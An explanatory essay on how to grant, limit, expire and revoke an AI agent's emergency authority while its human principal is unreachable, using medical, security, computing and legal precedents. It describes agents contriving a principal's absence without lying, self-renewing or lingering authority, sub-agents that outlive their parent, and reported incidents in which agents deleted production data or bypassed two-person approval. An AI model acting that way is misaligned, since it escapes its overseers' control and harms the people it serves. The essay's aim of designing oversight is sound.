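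In routine cases, little seems to be lost when ambulance crews follow written orders instead of calling a physician. *On-line medical command in theory and practice* (Erder, Davidson and Cheney, 1989) found that physicians departed from the written protocol in only 3.7 percent of calls, and that crews who called a physician spent eight minutes longer at the scene on average. In *On-line Medical Direction*, a study of 245 cases, physicians gave orders in 47, many of them for treatments that standing orders already allowed. *On-line medical control versus protocol-based prehospital care* (Rottman, Schriger and Charlop, 1997) found that protocols slightly improved time at the scene and the choice of treatment for three types of complaint.

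Some evidence favours calling a physician. Erder and colleagues also found that 5.5 percent of patients improved when crews contacted a physician, compared with 3.2 percent when they didn't, though the two groups may have differed in how ill they were. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* lists harder questions that physicians handle, such as whether a patient who refuses care is fit to make that decision. All these studies concern physicians who could be reached. They support writing down the answers to common questions in advance, but they don't test whether paramedics declare a communication failure only when one has occurred.

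### Breaking the glass

Hospitals use a looser design for patient records. A clinician can "break the glass" to open a record that the system would normally withhold. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual safeguards as a compulsory justification, an automatic log and a later review. Hospitals need an override because, as *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* notes, care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. But the clinician who wants the record also decides whether there is an emergency, and the override doesn't require anyone to be unreachable.

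In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives Norwegian figures, possibly from the same logs, showing that 12,298 staff, about 45 percent of users, had used overrides to open roughly half of 100,000 patients' records.

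Most of those staff were probably doing their jobs under rules that were too strict. But the volume makes the later review nearly useless. At five minutes each, reviewing 50,000 records would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or over two years. A clinician who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity would be hard to find among so many legitimate entries.

The engineer should therefore count how often her agent uses its emergency authority. If it rents storage three nights a week, she should buy a bigger disk or add small rentals to the agent's ordinary permissions. Then an unusual use will stand out, and she will have time to read the report on it.

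### Who establishes that the principal is absent?

A paramedic who personally declares that contact has failed gains little from a false claim and has to complete extra paperwork, but an AI agent trained to finish tasks may gain the freedom to finish its task. The agent could gain that freedom without lying. For example, it could send its question to an inbox its supervising engineer checks once a week, or wait until three in the morning to raise a problem it noticed at nine in the evening, and then report truthfully that nobody replied. An agent that gains authority when people can't be reached should therefore not be the one to confirm that they can't be reached.

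An outsider can also keep her from replying, or pretend to be her. Someone with her password could reply "I'm here, leave it with me", and the agent would wait while the disk filled.

The simplest evidence that the engineer is unreachable is a status she sets herself. Before going to bed, she can mark herself "away until eight" in an app that requires her fingerprint. Someone who can only block her messages can't set that status. This works for planned absences such as sleep and flights, but unplanned ones, such as a sudden illness or a failed network, need other evidence.

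| Remedy | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check: a separate service contacts the principal and records the result | The agent asked badly or never asked | An outsider blocks the service's messages as well |
| Second channel: a phone call as well as a message | One account is broken or stolen | One cause cuts both channels |
| Delay with notice: people hear what the agent will do and when, and can stop it | The principal is slow, or a colleague can see that the plan is wrong | The harm comes before the delay ends, or nobody reads the notice |
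| Deputy: another person decides | The absence is long, or the question needs judgement | The deputy is asleep, badly informed or cut off too |

The independent check matters most because it stops the agent from controlling the evidence. The service can also look for signs that the engineer is around. If she approved a colleague's code ten minutes ago, she isn't asleep, and the agent's message probably didn't reach her. Looking for these signs means monitoring her, so the service should report only whether she has been active.

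A second way of contacting someone is easy to add, but its value depends on the two channels failing independently. Suppose an engineer sleeps through half of her messages and one phone call in ten. If these failures were unrelated, she would miss both one time in twenty. If the message and the call both go to a phone with a flat battery, she will miss both every time. Calling a landline or a colleague would help more than adding a third app to the same phone.

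These remedies can show only that several attempts to reach someone failed, not that the person is absent, and a determined intruder might defeat all of them. The scope of the authority has to allow for that risk, because someone may work hard to fake an absence that would let the agent delete the backups, but has little reason to fake one that would release only $100 for storage.

### Deputies

A human deputy can handle questions the engineer never foresaw. The deputy needs to know the job exists, see the servers directly and have clear authority to refuse. If the engineer returns and wants something her deputy turned down, the agent should tell her that the deputy refused and why, then follow her decision.

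A junior deputy may find it difficult to refuse. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the aviation term "authority gradient" for differences in rank or experience that stop people from raising concerns. They expect a similar problem in AI agents, because agents trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge a request. They also suggest naming a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first misses a deadline for proving its progress. This replaces a failed agent, but the backup cannot consult an absent principal either.

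An AI deputy is available all night, but adding a second agent can make things worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, on the same jobs, with every agent running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

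With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often and noticed fewer harms. They were also less likely to fix the harms they noticed, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap across the models.

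Giving one coder responsibility for the whole program's safety and permission to change any file raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Making every coder personally responsible didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when told to look for safety problems.

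This is fairly strong evidence that one agent with a clear duty works better than several sharing it, at least on that task. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points, and lapses in responsibility explained them less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, used another Claude model to label the agents' behaviour, and didn't study an absent principal. Still, an engineer who wants an AI deputy should name a single agent, make it answerable for the whole system and let it veto or pause the other agents' actions. It should not be able to approve an action outside her grant, since only a person can give live authority.

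### Conditions in an access-control system

Access-control systems decide whether a user or program may open a file or run a command. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) extends one common type to cover agents. A principal can limit a delegation to certain resources, conditions or a period of time. The principal can also limit how many times agents may pass the authority on, or require several people to approve it, such as two out of three managers.

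In their main example, a user called Bob delegates to agent1 for one hour. The system lets agent1 view a folder only if all of these hold:

- Bob's delegation to agent1 is still in force.
- agent1 has a session open in the engineering department's area.
- The folder belongs to that area.
- Bob himself may view the folder.

The system checks these facts at each request. If the hour runs out or someone closes the session, agent1 loses access without anyone having to find and cancel a password. If Bob loses his own access to the folder, the agent loses the access it had through him. So an agent can never get more access from Bob than he has himself, whereas a copied password might still work after his role changes.

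The engineer could add "free disk space is below 5 percent" and "the engineer is unreachable" as conditions. Ibrahim and Li prove that their method does not change people's existing permissions and gives agents access only through a valid delegation. The proofs assume that the recorded facts are true. If the agent itself can enter the disk reading into the system, it can satisfy the disk condition at any time.

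### Credentials that carry their own limits

The storage provider is a separate company and can't look things up in the engineer's system, so she could give the agent a credential that contains its own limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one designed at Google and named as a variation on the web cookie. A cookie usually gives whoever holds it full access to an account, while a macaroon includes a list of restrictions, called caveats.

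The design uses a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. The provider starts with a secret key K and computes a chain:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "rent storage only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 8 a.m.")

The agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. When it presents them, the provider recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂, and checks that the request meets both caveats. Before passing the macaroon to another agent, the agent can add a restriction by using s₂ as the key for a new line. It can't remove the eight o'clock limit, because that would require s₁, which it never received.

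Some restrictions depend on facts that the provider can't observe. For these, Birgisson and colleagues use third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from another named service. In their example, a user must prove to a storage service that he is logged in elsewhere, and the proof may be valid for only minutes or seconds. The engineer could require proof from her monitoring service that the disk is nearly full and proof from a paging service that she hasn't answered. If each proof lasted five minutes and the paging service stopped issuing its proofs when she replied, the agent's authority would end within five minutes of her reply.

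Macaroons have three weaknesses. Anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. A caveat of "at most $100" might apply to each request separately, so the agent could spend $100 ten times unless the provider keeps a running total. If the network failure that cuts off the engineer also cuts off the paging service, the agent can't get its proof and has to go to its fallback state.

### Enforcement outside the model

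These methods put the decision about permission somewhere the agent can't change it. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues for the same arrangement in weapons and cyber operations. Safeguards inside a model share its blind spots, so an enemy who can mislead the model about its situation may also mislead it about what it is allowed to do. He wants a separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware, that treats the AI as a black box and controls only its authority to act. It would apply his rule of pausing high-stakes actions and aborting them if approval doesn't arrive, and could also hand a decision to a person.

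Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar for civilian agents. Low-stakes, reversible work could run on standing permissions. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the current task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the agent's permissions and those of every agent it had delegated to.

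An outside check would have caught some of the behaviour that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported, because an agent's arguments have no effect on a payment server that doesn't take them as input. But the check depends on accurate inputs and sound rules. It will approve a harmful rental if the disk reading is false, and it has to run on a different server from the one whose disk is filling up.

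Aborting can itself do harm, as with the Patriot crew in Kuwait. In such cases, the principal has to decide in advance what the agent should do, as San Diego did for its paramedics, or accept any loss that aborting causes.

### Rules or purposes?

A rule that is precise enough for a machine to check may still be the wrong rule. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that no closed list of rules can capture what a principal wants. They describe an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent has broken no rule, but she cares about supervising her students and would object to the pattern.

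They think more rules wouldn't fully solve this, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. A principal may be happy for the agent to turn down journalists, for example, but not one who is a long-standing collaborator. They want the principal to write down her purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it should call a person. After each run, she would inspect what the agent did and revise the text. If she can't follow the agent's record or change its instructions in time, they think she should postpone using it for high-risk work.

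The main difficulty is that the agent must apply the purposes itself. Curtis LeMay knew the purpose of American nuclear strategy and drew conclusions from it that Eisenhower hadn't approved. It is also easier for an intruder to present a harmful act as serving a purpose than as falling within a spending limit. Baum and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models do well on tidy ethical examples but struggle to pick out what matters morally in noisy surroundings. Learning from inspection also suits frequent tasks, such as answering dozens of emails an hour, better than an authority the agent may use once a year.

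Rules should set the outer limit on what the agent may do, and the agent should use the stated purposes only to choose among permitted actions or to hold back. In the Furtherance orders, for example, a stated purpose of answering the attacker would have given a commander a reason to spare China if the Soviet Union alone had attacked. The drawback is that an agent will sometimes stand by when the principal would have wanted it to break a rule. That is usually acceptable in an online shop, but much harder to accept in an ambulance.

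### A grant for one night

Suppose the engineer has finished the move to the new server and wants her agent to look after the shop overnight. She writes this grant:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the shop taking orders, at the lowest cost, without losing records or exposing customers' data |
| Allowed without asking | Restart a stalled web server, up to three times |
| Trigger for renting storage | Free disk space is below 5 percent, and neither the engineer nor her deputy has answered for 15 minutes |
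| Evidence | A reading from the monitoring service, and a record from the paging service that it messaged and rang both people |
| Scope | Rent storage from the current provider, up to $100 in total |
| Always needs a person | Deleting backups, moving customers' data, changing permissions |
| Anything else | Ask; if nobody answers, take only the listed fallback steps, which include pausing orders and shutting down safely |
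| Report | A message after each use, and by eight a log of the readings, the attempts to reach someone and the options considered |
| End | Eight in the morning; authority to rent also ends when either person answers |

A permission server on a separate machine holds the payment details and applies the limits. It accepts replies only if the person confirms them with a fingerprint on a registered phone.

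At 2:50 a.m. free space falls to 4 percent. The monitoring service confirms this, and the paging service messages and rings the engineer and her deputy. By 3:05 neither has answered, so the permission server will release up to $100. The provider offers a small plan for $40 and a larger one for $90 that is cheaper per gigabyte. The rules allow either, but the $40 plan fits the purpose better because it is enough to last until morning. The agent rents it and sends its report.

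On another night, an intruder who has stolen the engineer's chat password hides the agent's messages from her and fills the disk with junk uploads. Then he uses her account to tell the agent to delete the old backups. The permission server ignores the message because nobody has confirmed it on her phone. The paging service rings her, and if she wakes, she learns of the attack. If she and her deputy both sleep through the calls, the agent may spend up to $100 on storage for the intruder's junk, but the backups survive.

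She never considered the third event. At 1:20 a.m. the company that houses her server warns that its cooling has failed and that it will cut the power at 2:00. It offers to move the shop to a data centre abroad at no charge. The agent can't accept, because moving customers' data needs a person's approval and nobody answers. The grant doesn't mention cooling, but its purpose still helps the agent choose among the fallback steps. At 1:45 it stops taking new orders, lets customers who are already paying finish, copies the latest records to the backup service and shuts down the database before the power goes.

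The shop stays closed until seven. If it usually takes $30 an hour at night, the engineer has lost $150 in sales that the move might have saved. The agent couldn't know whether she would have accepted the offer or refused it because she had promised customers to keep their data in the country. In the morning she reads its log and finds that the company has a second site 50 miles away. She changes the grant to allow a move there, but moving the data abroad still needs a person's approval.

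## How can authority be made to expire?

The engineer's one-night grant ends at eight in the morning even if she forgets about it. She can revoke it sooner, but the revocation works only if it reaches whatever enforces the agent's permissions. If her connection fails at four, she can't revoke the grant until the connection returns, but the grant still expires at eight.

A revocation can fail even after a system has confirmed it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permissions before it uses a tool. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. When Liu and colleagues cut one receiver's link to its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender could reasonably believe it had taken effect. The disconnected gateways then let through all 112 calls sent to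 them, out of 225 in the whole test. That share follows from how the experimenters divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

A second test used an agent that chose its own next steps. Across twenty runs in which the revocation reached only some gateways, the agent made 145 further changes to files and databases. It made none when the revocation reached every gateway. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change.

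### Leases

Computer scientists faced this problem earlier with shared files. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving each holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". A workstation that copies a file from a server also receives a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. Until the lease ends, the server won't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed. If the workstation crashes, others have to wait at most ten seconds to change the file.

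The holder can keep renewing the lease while the connection works. If a renewal is lost, the authority ends instead of continuing as it would after a lost revocation. To end a lease on a file without contacting every holder, the server can leave the file out of the next renewal and let the current term run out. The engineer's permission server could likewise send her agent a renewal signal every few minutes and stop when she tells it to.

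Short leases added little traffic. For file accesses measured during one programming job, a ten-second lease needed a tenth of the checking messages that a workstation would send if it asked before every use. The server's total traffic was 4.5 percent higher than with a lease that never ended. But Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were too rare to affect average delays. For an agent that may be out of contact for hours, failures are the main consideration, and a ten-second lease would stop the agent at almost every interruption.

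Renewing many leases together takes fewer messages than renewing each one separately. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues grouped files into volumes and cut messages at the server by 40 percent compared with a standard scheme, in a simulation based on web traffic. An agent with thirty permissions could likewise renew them all at once, but this would also extend the ones it no longer needs.

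An automatic renewal shows that the server is running and the connection works, but not that the principal still wants the job done. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp call it "ghost execution" when valid credentials go on authorising work after its purpose has ended. They point out that refreshing a credential at three in the morning doesn't re-authorise a task set up at nine. The engineer therefore needs two limits: a short lease that the server can renew through the night, and an eight o'clock end to the task that only she can extend.

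### How long should a lease last?

Suppose the link between the permission server and the agent has outages whose lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours. An outage that has already lasted an hour will then last another two hours on average, the same as a new one. The chance that an outage outlasts a lease with L hours left is e^(−L/2).

| Time left when the link fails | Chance that the lease lapses | Average working time lost per outage | Average time a faulty agent keeps running | Longest time it can keep running |
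|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 73 minutes | 47 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3 hours | 22% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes | 3 hours |
| 7 hours | 3% | 4 minutes | 116 minutes | 7 hours |

The last two columns assume that the agent needs stopping from the moment the link fails. The longer lease is only moderately worse on average, because most outages end well before seven hours. But an intruder who has taken over the agent and can cut the link will keep it cut, so the principal should plan for the full seven hours.

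The time left also depends on when the agent renews. An agent that renews a seven-hour lease every ten minutes will have nearly seven hours left whenever the link fails. If it renews only at the last moment, outages will begin at random points in the term, and about 28 percent of them will outlast the lease.

The best length depends on how quickly an unsupervised agent becomes dangerous. Suppose that it goes wrong at a constant rate of h per hour, that it is worth c an hour while it works properly, and that it does d of harm an hour once it has gone wrong. It should keep its authority until the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected gain, which happens after

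(1/h) ln(1 + c/d) hours.

If the agent has a 1 percent chance of going wrong each hour, is worth $30 an hour and could do $600 of harm an hour, the lease should last just under five hours. At $3,000 of harm an hour, it should last one hour. The length of the outages doesn't affect the answer, because longer outages raise the gain and the risk from a longer lease in the same proportion. Longer outages do make the lease lapse more often, so it should be somewhat longer if restarting a stopped job is expensive.

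The engineer can set different time limits for different permissions. Suppose a narrower set, such as restarting the web server and clearing the agent's own temporary files, provides $20 of the $30 an hour but limits the possible harm to $100 an hour. By the same reasoning, the agent would then have its full permissions for the first two hours out of contact and the narrower ones for up to 18, which covers any night. These figures are invented, and nobody will know the failure rate precisely. But having a narrower set to fall back on lets her end the dangerous permissions sooner without stopping the agent altogether.

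### Ending after an event, a number of uses or a sum

Authority can end when a piece of work does, so nobody has to guess how long the work will take, as they would when setting a time limit. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to one file finds that it must also change a second file. PORTICO gives it access to the second file and removes that access once the tests pass.

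In ten trials where the agent tried to use a permission after the work that justified it had finished, PORTICO refused every time. An otherwise identical system without this kind of expiry allowed all ten attempts. The two systems did equally well on the tasks themselves. The trials were few, and each included a late attempt by design, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often agents would need it.

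The agent can't reopen a closed permission by saying that it needs the permission again. Reopening it takes a new event from a source the system trusts, such as a person's approval or the start of another phase of work. A permission that expires on an event also needs a time limit, because the event may never happen. Without a limit, the second file would stay open if the tests never passed.

Limiting the number of uses and the amount spent caps the damage however long the principal is away. The engineer's grant allows three restarts and $100 of storage, and a faulty agent can't exceed either by working faster. But unused authority doesn't run out, so $100 left over in March would still be available in October. A spending limit also doesn't restrict free actions, such as deleting the backups.

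Tracking how much of a limit an agent has used is harder when replies go missing. If the agent orders $40 of storage and the connection drops before the provider confirms it, the permission server should count the $40 as spent unless it later receives evidence that the order failed. Otherwise the agent could order again and spend the same $40 twice. The safest grant combines several limits and ends when the first one is reached.

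### Tasks that are half done

At 7:50 the agent is about to start moving the orders table, which takes 25 minutes. If its authority ends at eight, the move will stop partway and the table will stay locked. The agent should therefore check before each step that it has time to finish the step or reverse it. Here it should leave the table for the engineer.

Some steps take longer than expected, so the fallback steps should have their own, slightly later deadline. Without one, an agent could keep "finishing" indefinitely, and its authority would have no expiry.

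Other systems may also still be holding instructions they accepted before the deadline. If the storage provider accepts an order at 7:59 and delivers at 8:02, the order was within the agent's authority. But if at 7:59 the agent schedules an order for 9:00, it has in effect extended its authority by an hour. The provider should check the agent's authority when a scheduled order runs, as well as when the agent submits it.

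### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Agents often start other agents, which can carry on after the first one stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can preserve an agent's authority, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials created from its own. A principal may see that the agent's program has exited, that a service has acknowledged the cancellation and that the agent's credential no longer works, yet a message already in a queue can still trigger a payment.

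Shutting down everything the agent started isn't always right either. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that acts for two principals. If the first withdraws her authority, stopping the worker would interrupt legitimate work for the second, but letting it run unchanged could let the first principal's unfinished jobs continue under the second's name. They propose recording whose authority each job depends on. A job may then continue only if the second principal's authority alone covers exactly the same operation.

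One method first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority. Each service that can carry out an action then blocks further actions under that authority, and the system accounts for every message still in transit. The system reports that the old authority can no longer cause any action, that some of it is still active, or that its status is unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the system always reports the status as unknown, however long it has waited.

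In their tests, a job that the agent had already scheduled still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task, or when it withdrew the authority without putting up the barriers. When the controller did both, withdrawing the authority and putting up the barriers, the system rejected the late job, even after a restart. These were small simulated tests without real outside services, so they are better evidence that the logic works than of how it would perform in a working company.

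Leases avoid some of this machinery if sub-agents inherit the deadline. Suppose the engineer's agent starts a sub-agent at 7:55 and gives it a fresh one-hour credential. The sub-agent can work until 8:55, and if it starts another in the same way just before 8:55, that one can work until almost 9:55. To prevent this, no credential should expire later than the one it came from. If each sub-agent also needs regular renewals from its parent, the whole group will stop soon after the parent does.

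Expiry matters more when the sub-agents belong to someone else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation loses "unilateral reach" once its agents work with those of other organisations. The engineer can't shut down an agent that her storage provider runs, but she can give it a credential that stops working at eight.

### Wrong clocks

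Authority that expires relies on clocks instead of messages, and only some clock errors are dangerous. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder will keep using a lease that has ended. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may let someone else change a file while the first holder still has a valid lease. Gray and Cheriton explain that the opposite errors only make the holder give up the lease too early and generate extra messages.

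They recommend that holders subtract the time the lease took to arrive and an allowance for clock error from the lease's length. If a 10-minute lease takes 2 seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds, the agent should stop after 9 minutes and 28 seconds. When the clocks disagree on the time of day but run at nearly the same speed, the server can send a duration instead of an end time.

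An agent's authority should expire by the permission server's clock, since a faulty or compromised agent could misread its own. The server should also check the time when it carries out each action. An agent whose lease ends at 8:00 might confirm at 7:59 that the lease is valid, freeze for five minutes because its computer is overloaded, and then send the order after the lease has expired. The engineer should also write the time zone into the grant, because 8:00 a.m. comes five hours later in New York than in London for most of the year.

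### When the principal is back but the authority continues

Under the engineer's grant, authority to rent storage ends when she or her deputy answers. At 6:40 she wakes, sees a disk warning on her own screen and starts clearing space by hand, without answering the agent. The permission server still lists her as away, so the agent may rent storage she no longer needs. If it is also clearing temporary files, the two could interfere with each other. Eisenhower's expiry clause had the same weakness, because it depended on a commander noticing that contact had returned.

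The paging service should therefore suspend the authority when it detects any sign that she is back, even if she hasn't replied. A false sign, such as an intruder logging in as her, would wrongly stop the agent while the disk fills. After suspending the authority, the service should ring her and restore it only if another fifteen minutes pass without an answer.

A principal can also become reachable again before she is fully able to give instructions. Bucci and colleagues distinguish between principals who are normally available, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. Someone recovering from surgery, for example, might answer messages while still heavily sedated. Bucci and colleagues would have the agent hold new instructions from an impaired principal and take only the actions she authorised beforehand. If she were unresponsive, authority would pass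 to a person she had named.

They would infer the state partly from how the principal behaves and responds, but leave open who has the authority to make that judgement. This gap is serious because a system that wrongly decided the engineer was impaired would ignore her instruction to stop the agent. It would be safer to put on hold instructions that widen the agent's authority and always obey those that narrow it.

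### Temporary powers that last

Putting an end date on an authority doesn't ensure that it ends if it can be renewed. In the 1970s the US Congress found that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933, and that about 470 provisions of federal law gave the government extra powers in an emergency. In 1976 it passed the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

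President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, so the United States has been in a state of emergency continuously for 47 years. Little (2025) put the number of national emergencies in force at around 40 in January 2025. Other counts are nearer 50, such as the 48 in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

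Automatic expiry has ended few of the early emergencies declared under the act. Presidents declared 33 between November 1979 and mid-September 2001. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, nine were still in force, presidents had formally ended 22, and only two had expired automatically. Before one of those two expired, the president had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Nobody seems to have either renewed or ended the other.

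A separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The government then continued it, and it remains on the list. If a late renewal works as well as a timely one, the deadline has little effect. A permission server should therefore require a new grant once the old one has lapsed.

Unlike the Furtherance orders, which went stale with no end date, these powers have lasted through dozens of end dates. Repeated renewal doesn't prove that a power is obsolete, since many of these emergencies support sanctions that successive governments have wanted to keep. But the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew them, and can do so by issuing a short notice. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

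An AI agent shouldn't be able to renew its own authority, and the person renewing it should see how the agent has used it. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, so they would probably approve most renewals too. Limiting the number of renewals would help. For example, an engineer might have to rewrite the grant from scratch after the third renewal, which would make her notice that it names a server she has replaced.

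Software credentials often have even weaker limits. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual ones as secrets that agents can copy, cover far more than the task needs and work for whoever holds them. An agent built on the coding tool Cursor used one to delete the live database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. The credential was meant for managing internet domains, but it also allowed deletion. No lease could have been short enough to interrupt the deletion. A credential that expired when the domain work finished might have prevented it, and one that covered only domains would have.

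That case comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 publicly reported incidents from two databases into 12 kinds of failure. An incident can count under more than one kind. In 44 incidents, about 6 percent, permission that a user had given for one purpose extended to others. Almost two-thirds of the 695 involved systems such as chatbots and voice assistants, with a user taking part at each step. The 6 percent is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often agents keep authority they should have lost.

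Expiry would not have prevented all 44 either. A time limit on stored copies could have reduced the material that Microsoft's Copilot kept returning from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. But in December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access was current, so the fault was letting the agent inherit it.

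### Checking authority at every action

Several recent proposals would check authority again whenever the agent acts, instead of relying on a decision made hours earlier. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases the agent's authority on the evidence that currently supports it. For example, tests might show that a trading agent is reliable in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer apply, and the system reduces what the agent may do even though the agent hasn't changed.

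Shajari tested a system that numbers each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it, then cuts the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system refuses it because the approval is out of date. The tests used only simulated trading and a check on a local gateway, so it is unclear how well this would work across several companies' systems.

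Santos-Grueiro's system checks whether the piece of work that justified a permission is still open, which a program on the same computer can often determine. Bucci and colleagues want checks to include whether the principal can still redirect or stop the agent. That is the most relevant question when the principal is away, but also the hardest for a machine to answer. Their paper proposes requirements for such a check but does not present a tested system.

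All of these checks can make an agent less available. In Gray and Cheriton's terms, checking before every action is a lease of zero length, so an agent that can't reach the checking service can't act until the outage ends. With the outages described earlier, it would be stopped for two hours on average, compared with 73 minutes if it held a lease with an hour left and four minutes if the lease had seven hours left. Requiring several services to agree reduces availability further. If three services each work 99.5 percent of the time and fail independently, there will be about 11 hours a month when at least one is down.

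The published tests provide little evidence about this loss. Liu and colleagues warn that counting only the calls a system blocks can hide the useful work it stops. A system could avoid the loss by letting the agent continue when a check fails, but then anyone who can disrupt the check can keep an expired authority in effect. Bucci and colleagues would have the system refuse by default and allow exceptions only where someone has justified them in advance, as in emergency care.

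The engineer can divide the agent's actions in the same way. A lease of several hours could cover restarting the web server, since a wrong restart does little harm. Renting storage could require a check within the last five minutes, and deleting backups would require her approval each time. The fallback steps should require no fresh check, because the agent will most need them when the checking service is down.

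## Who answers for what an agent did while its principal was away?

The engineer's grant lets her agent spend up to $100 on storage. Suppose a fault in the permission server lets it spend $400 one night. The provider will still bill her, and she may have to pay even though she never agreed to that amount. The rules on when one person must answer for what another did in her name are centuries old, and courts developed them for human agents.

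### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Suppose the engineer instead leaves a human technician in charge of the shop and tells him he may rent up to $100 of storage. Her permission gives him actual authority to do that. He also has implied authority to do whatever the job ordinarily involves, such as accepting the provider's standard terms or restarting the server to connect the new disk. Implied authority is a form of actual authority, so it stops where he should know she would object. Deleting the backups would also free up space, but he couldn't reasonably infer that she wanted that.

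Apparent authority depends on what the engineer has led other people to believe. If she told the provider last year that the technician handles her storage and never mentioned a limit, the provider can hold her to a $400 order. She can then claim her loss from the technician, because he ignored his instructions. Vollans notes in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that an outsider can't rely on an agent's own claims about his authority, so the technician can't create apparent authority by vouching for himself. According to legalguide.ie's *Types of Agency*, the engineer can't enforce the order against the provider unless she ratifies it, which means adopting it afterwards as her own.

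An AI agent that uses its principal's login and payment card looks to the provider like someone with full authority. If the principal set a $100 limit in a note the provider has never seen, the limit would probably not help her in a dispute. A limit written into the agent's credential, as a macaroon allows, would help much more, because the provider can read it before accepting the order.

### Agency of necessity

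In some emergencies, a human agent can bind the principal without any of these kinds of authority. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters gives four conditions for this "agency of necessity". The agent must already have the principal's property in his care, there must be a commercial need to act, contacting the principal must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the agent must act in good faith in the principal's interest. His actions must also be reasonable.

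A company that runs AI agents for customers might be an agent of necessity, though the AI agents themselves can't be, because a program isn't a legal person. Suppose the engineer pays a hosting company to look after her servers, and the company leaves an AI agent in charge at night. Three English cases suggest what the company would have to show if the AI agent exceeded her instructions.

In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a strike then delayed unloading at Weymouth. When staff found some of the tomatoes going bad, they sold them locally without asking the owner. The Court of Appeal made the company pay damages because it could have asked him. The hosting company would need evidence that it had tried to reach the engineer, and that its agent had asked her as soon as it noticed the problem.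 Its case would probably fail if the agent had waited until she was asleep.

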